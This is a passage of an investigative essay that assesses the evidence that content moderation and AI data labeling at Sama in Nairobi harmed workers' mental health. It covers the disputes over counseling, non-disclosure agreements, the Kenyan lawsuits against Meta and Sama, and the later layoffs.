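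Savio and colleagues, who work for TaskUs, provide the best contrary evidence. They followed 311 of the company's moderators, all of whom had access to its resilience program. Average secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 in the first three months of the job to 21.5 several months later, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly. But TaskUs had screened these workers before hiring them, some had already done the job for up to three months at the first survey, and only 131 remained by the last. If the people doing worst had quit, the average would look steady. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Dark's statement that the work inflicts lifelong PTSD on almost everyone who does it.

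Surveys of current staff probably underestimate the harm, since they miss people who left because of it. Kanyanya's figure probably overestimates the rate among all Sama moderators, because he saw only people who were suing. Conditions may also have been worse in Nairobi than at the companies that let researchers in. The evidence suggests that the work injures some moderators, and that daily contact with disturbing material is probably part of the reason. The proportion injured could be anywhere from one in twenty to well over half, depending on the workplace and who measures it.

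### From the group to one man

None of these rates can show what happened to Wambalo. Suppose moderation caused the whole difference between the two American groups on the PTSD questionnaire, where 26.3% of moderators scored above the cutoff, compared with 15.4% of the other group. Then about 41 of every 100 moderators above the cutoff would have scored below it in another job, and the rest would have been above it anyway. If the comparison rate is instead 8.4%, the top of the general-population range, the 41 rises to 68. In either case, the figures don't show which moderators the job harmed.

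Showing that the work caused Wambalo's aversion to sex would take the kind of history the Barcelona doctors had. A clinician would want to know when the aversion began, what his health and marriage were like before, and whether he had other symptoms or took any medication that could explain it. Loss of sexual interest has many causes, including depression. His own explanation is plausible, since the complaint matches the material he says he reviewed and other moderators reported much the same, but no clinical assessment of him has been published to confirm it.

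### Does the evidence apply to text?

Wambalo worked with images and video, but the Sama teams that labeled data for OpenAI read text. The manual's rule about exposure to details doesn't exclude written accounts. Gauthier and colleagues included text in their definition of moderation but didn't report separate results for it, so their rates may not apply to people who only read.

Woodhams and Duran suspect that video with sound is riskier than material that involves only one sense, because it leaves more sensory detail in memory, but they cite no study that measured the difference in this kind of work. Readers also imagine what a text describes. In the experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues, people who saw blurred images put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, and their anxiety rose as much as that of people who saw the images unblurred. A written description leaves even more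 to the imagination. A labeler may also spend several minutes on one long passage, whereas a Facebook moderator had 50 seconds per post. Reading may well be less harmful on average, but assuming it is safe would be rash.

The case that testing AI causes psychological injury is even more speculative. Gauthier and colleagues expect similar risks where testers see disturbing output repeatedly and get little support, but they did not study any testers. Some of the 26 people in their comparison group labeled data for a living, and none of them had current PTSD, which suggests that labeling itself is not the hazard.

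## The dispute over counseling and responsibility

Sama accepts that its moderators in Nairobi reviewed graphic material, but it denies that the work made them ill and says it gave them professional help throughout. Meta and OpenAI have both pointed to Sama as responsible for the workers' care. Some labelers said they could rarely see a counselor, Gebrekidan saw one and found him unhelpful, and Wambalo wanted people with more expertise. Sama's answers address some of these complaints much better than others.

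### The companies' defense

Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice president, gave the fullest account of the company's support for moderators in a May 2023 affidavit, which the Employment and Labour Relations Court summarized in its ruling the next month. She said that before recruits reviewed any posts, trainers showed them samples of the content, wellness staff assessed their resilience, and any recruit could turn the job down. Moderators could then set their screens to blur images, remove color, hide faces or mute videos. They had a session with a counselor every two weeks and could ask for another at any hour. Their medical insurance covered mental health, up to 1 million shillings for inpatient care and 50,000 shillings (about $400) for outpatient care. She also said that they had an hour for lunch and two 15-minute tea breaks, and that Sama did not discipline people for reviewing too few posts.

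If all of that is accurate, the program was substantial. Alwala attached the wellness policy and the counselors' credentials, and she made her claims under oath in a case where the moderators' lawyers could challenge them. Workers can fall ill even under a careful employer, so evidence of injury doesn't by itself show that the counseling was poor.

Sama told Perrigo much the same about the text-labeling project for OpenAI, saying that workers could have individual or group sessions with licensed therapists at any time. Sama also says it has left this kind of work, with its exit from moderation and all language work due to be complete by March 2023.

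OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing mental health provision. Its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited exposure to explicit content, used specially trained workers for sensitive material, and let people opt out without penalty. OpenAI did not claim to have checked this. A client with a $200,000 contract may reasonably rely on a contractor's assurances, but its statement is then not independent evidence that workers had these protections.

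Meta says publicly that it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading" conditions, according to TimesLIVE's *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). This requirement doesn't show what conditions the workers in Nairobi actually received.

Both sides agree that counseling existed. The four labelers who spoke to Perrigo said they were entitled to it, and the moderators asked the court for psychiatric care "in place of" the wellness counseling they already had. Replying that Sama provided counseling therefore rebuts a claim that hardly anyone has made.

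### Whether workers could use it

All four of those labelers said that sessions were rare because managers wanted more output. Two had been offered only group sessions, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests to see a counselor alone. Sama said it was "incorrect" that workers had only group sessions. Both accounts could be true if Sama's policy allowed individual sessions but a particular manager did not follow it.

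The disagreement over workload matters here too. A 45-minute session takes up a twelfth of a nine-hour shift. A labeler who attended one would miss about six passages by Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or 12 to 21 by the workers' figure of 150 to 250. Labelers also earned commission for speed and accuracy, so falling behind could lose them money as well as displease a manager. The workers' complaint about counseling is easy to believe if they are right about the quota, but if Sama is right, it is harder to see what kept them away.

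These four anonymous sources, out of about three dozen labelers, worked on text for OpenAI, so their experience may not apply to Facebook moderators like Wambalo. Gebrekidan, who moderated Facebook, swore that she once stood up and screamed while watching a killing on video. Her colleagues told the team leader, who sent her to a counselor. She could therefore get help, at least in an emergency, but she objected that the counselors mostly nodded and listened for 30 to 45 minutes.

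Alwala also disputed Yilma's account of the pace, saying that 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would mean a day of about 16 hours, which Yilma had not worked. But Yilma had given 60 seconds as the maximum. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 items take a little over eight hours. Alwala's arithmetic doesn't disprove Yilma's account, although her statement that Sama never disciplined anyone over speed might, if the personnel files support it.

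Access to care also depends on whether managers act on medical advice. In October 2021 a consultant psychiatrist, Pius Kigamwa, diagnosed Yilma with insomnia related to her changing hours and recommended day shifts while she recovered. She swore that she told managers and that little changed. Alwala said Yilma had asked for only one week of day shifts, had received it and had never asked again. Yilma did get one such week in late 2019, almost two years before the diagnosis, so Alwala's answer fits that earlier request better than the later one.

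OpenAI believed that labelers could opt out, but a labeler who asked to move to other work might have lost the bonus for explicit material, a good part of her income, even if no one punished her for asking.

### What workers could talk about

Gebrekidan swore that she had signed a non-disclosure agreement and was not allowed to discuss the details of her job with her family. Odongo reports that many moderators signed agreements that prevented them from getting suitable care, because they could not explain to therapists what was causing their symptoms.

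Sama has denied gagging anyone. Alwala said that a court had ordered the parties in an earlier suit not to discuss it in the press, and that Sama had emailed staff about the order and told them to send media inquiries through its office. Her explanation does not address the more serious complaint, which is about speaking to families and therapists.

The agreements probably did not stop moderators from talking to Sama's own counselors, whose job was to hear about the work. But a worker without a lawyer could easily have thought that the agreement barred talking to an outside psychiatrist, whether or not a court would enforce it against a patient, and many of these workers depended on Sama for their right to live in Kenya. If so, the agreements would have discouraged them from seeking the specialist help that Wambalo says they needed. The agreements may also have done some harm directly. In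 the study by Gauthier and colleagues, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms, though people who feel worse may also talk less.

The moderators want the court to declare the agreements invalid. The practice seems to have continued elsewhere in the industry. In a newer suit, 30 former workers filed an exit form that barred them from disclosing anything about the company or their work for five years, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, an August 2026 report in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

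### Whether it could have worked

Gebrekidan said Sama's counselors were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists. Alwala said they were qualified because the Kenya Counselling and Psychological Association had accredited them or admitted them as associates. The two claims don't contradict each other, since a counselor can hold a professional credential without being a psychologist, or a psychiatrist who can diagnose PTSD and prescribe medication.

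Referral is the weak point in Sama's defense. Alwala said the counselors could send people for specialized treatment, but in the judge's summary she gave no number of referrals. She also said that nobody had reported using up the insurance, which could mean either that the cover was generous or that few people ever reached a specialist. Gebrekidan swore that the cover was barely enough to pay for real treatment.

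Research on such programs gives Sama limited support. The best evidence in its favor is the TaskUs study, in which average symptoms hardly rose among moderators with access to a resilience program. But the study had no comparison group without the program, so it cannot show that counseling kept symptoms down. TaskUs also sells moderation services and so benefits from the finding. Sama ran a different program.

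The evidence on screen settings is less encouraging. In the experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues, volunteers who saw blurred images became as anxious as those who saw the originals. Blurring was the first safeguard on Sama's list. However, the experiment was one short session with still images, not months of work, and the volunteers could not turn the blur on and off. Blurring may still help experienced moderators who can recognize a violation from its outline.

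When Sama closed its moderation business, it promised staff 12 months of wellness support after their last day. The symptoms Kanyanya recorded had lasted at least that long, so probably many moderators were still ill when the support was due to end.

Sama has good answers to the charge that it offered no counseling and plausible answers to some complaints about access, but it has produced no evidence that its counselors could treat the injuries Wambalo and his colleagues describe. This does not show that the counselors were incompetent, but it suggests that Wambalo was right to focus on whether they could treat those injuries.

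### Two lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook for Sama, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. His allegations included human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks such cases. Wambalo joined a separate case, the moderators' suit of March 2023. Reporters often confuse the two because the same Kenyan lawyers and British non-profit, Foxglove, support both.

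CBS News reported that Wambalo is suing Sama and Meta. The court papers also name Majorel, the contractor that took over Facebook's moderation from Sama. OpenAI is not a party, so a win for the moderators would not determine its duties to the people who labeled its text.

The moderators say Sama dismissed them in retaliation for Motaung's suit. About 260 people were due to lose their jobs at the end of March 2023. The moderators called the redundancy a sham because Meta still needed the work done, and alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Sama said it had decided to concentrate on labeling images and video. The moderators' case is about dismissal at least as much as trauma, and they could win on one and lose on the other.

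### Who employed the moderators

Yilma swore that Meta controlled the training materials, the software, work standards, the number of moderators, their pay and the arrangements for psychological support. The moderators also showed the court that Meta called its reviewers "our moderator" and called companies like Sama its partners.

Unusually for a company in its position, Sama insisted that it was responsible, saying that it employed the moderators and that its own managers supervised their work. Meta's contract was with Sama's parent company, which had passed the moderation on to Sama. Moderators used Meta's software because they were reviewing posts on Meta's sites. Meta argued that it had signed no contract with the moderators and so could neither grant nor refuse them medical care.

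Meta's two positions are compatible, since a customer can insist on good conditions without becoming the employer, but there is some tension between them. If Meta can require contractors to provide industry-leading support, it has some power over what workers receive and could ask for proof that they receive it. That comes close to Wambalo's view that it was the big companies' job to know. His view requires only that the companies had a duty to check, whereas the moderators' legal case against Meta depends largely on the harder claim that it employed them.

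On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the principal employer and Sama its agent, and that content moderation was "inherently hazardous". He blocked the redundancies until trial and ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of wellness counseling. The following year, Wambalo asked on television for almost exactly the same care.

It is unclear whether any moderator received that care. DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (2023) reports that mediation began in August and collapsed in October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused the companies of stalling, while Sama said it remained eager to settle. In December another judge, Mathews Nderi, refused to hold Meta in contempt, finding that it had not deliberately defied the court. DW described that dispute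 as one over unpaid wages, and the ruling does not show that any moderator saw a psychiatrist.

### The appeal rulings of September 2024

The Court of Appeal issued two judgments with opposing outcomes on 20 September 2024. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), three judges dismissed Meta's attempts to be removed from both suits. Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. The judges replied that whether Meta employed them was a question of fact for the lower court to decide after hearing evidence.

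In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), the same three judges set aside Ongaya's entire ruling, including the order for psychiatric care. They again found that he had decided central questions too soon, this time whether the moderators were ill and why, before either side's evidence had been tested at trial. Sama's lawyer had told the judges that the moderators produced only one medical report, which disclosed insomnia. Yilma's diagnosis fits that description, and her psychiatrist had linked it to her working hours. The moderators' lawyers filed Kanyanya's reports less than three months later.

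Accounts of the case often include only the first judgment. In a March 2026 overview of the Kenyan suits, Toussaint Nothias of New York University describes Ongaya's order for psychiatric care and calls the appeal a significant blow to Meta, but doesn't mention that the appeal court overturned the order the same day. Meta lost its argument about jurisdiction, but it avoided a finding that it was the moderators' employer and an order to pay for their treatment. When Wambalo appeared on *60 Minutes* two months after the appeal ruling, he was asking for psychiatric care that the moderators had been granted and then lost on appeal.

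Nothias notes that both suits can now go to trial. The moderators' case, however, has stalled since the court postponed its February 2026 ruling. In November 2026, Ngugi still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta could distance itself from the welfare of workers it never formally employed. By then, the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that monitors technology companies in Africa, was calling for compensation, official investigations and tighter rules for the outsourcing industry.

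### How much the moderators want

Published figures for the claim range from tens of millions of dollars to $1.6 billion. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* gives the most detailed breakdown. Each moderator wants a year's gross salary, 10 million shillings for unfair labor practices and 20 million for violations of rights. For 185 people, the two fixed sums come to 5.55 billion shillings, or about $43 million.

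Odongo puts the claim of almost 190 moderators at 3.6 billion shillings, or about 19 million each. A few days or weeks earlier, The Standard, the newspaper he wrote for, had given the same total for the suit by 30 workers, which would be 120 million each. One of these reports is probably mistaken, and the itemized figures are a safer guide to Wambalo's case.

The $1.6 billion figure comes from a third lawsuit. PYMNTS's *Meta's $1.6B Kenya Court Case Revives Online Safety Debate* connects the figure with victims of hate crime, and Nothias explains that the plaintiffs want a restitution fund for people harmed by hateful Facebook posts during Ethiopia's civil war. Lawyers, Guns & Money's blog post *AI and the Exploitation of Kenyan Workers* (2026) quotes a news report that African workers were suing Meta and Sama for more than that amount. Mutemi leads the third case too, which may explain the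 confusion.

### After Sama gave up moderation

Sama continued to label data for Meta for three years after it stopped moderating Facebook. In April 2026 it received formal notice that Meta was ending a major contract in Nairobi. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, and it issued redundancy notices. Odongo calls the people who lost their jobs content moderators and says they had to look after their mental health alone. They were more likely data labelers, since Sama had already stopped moderating, and it is unknown how many of them had handled disturbing material.

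Conditions across the industry show little sign of having improved since Wambalo's time. The Standard reports that, according to court papers in the suit by 30 former workers, the working day was eight hours and 26 minutes from January 2026, with the break cut to 30 minutes. Alwala had sworn in 2023 that Sama's moderators got an hour and a half. The newer workers' papers also included what appeared to be a manual for training AI, so the complaints that began with Facebook moderators now extend to people who train chatbots.
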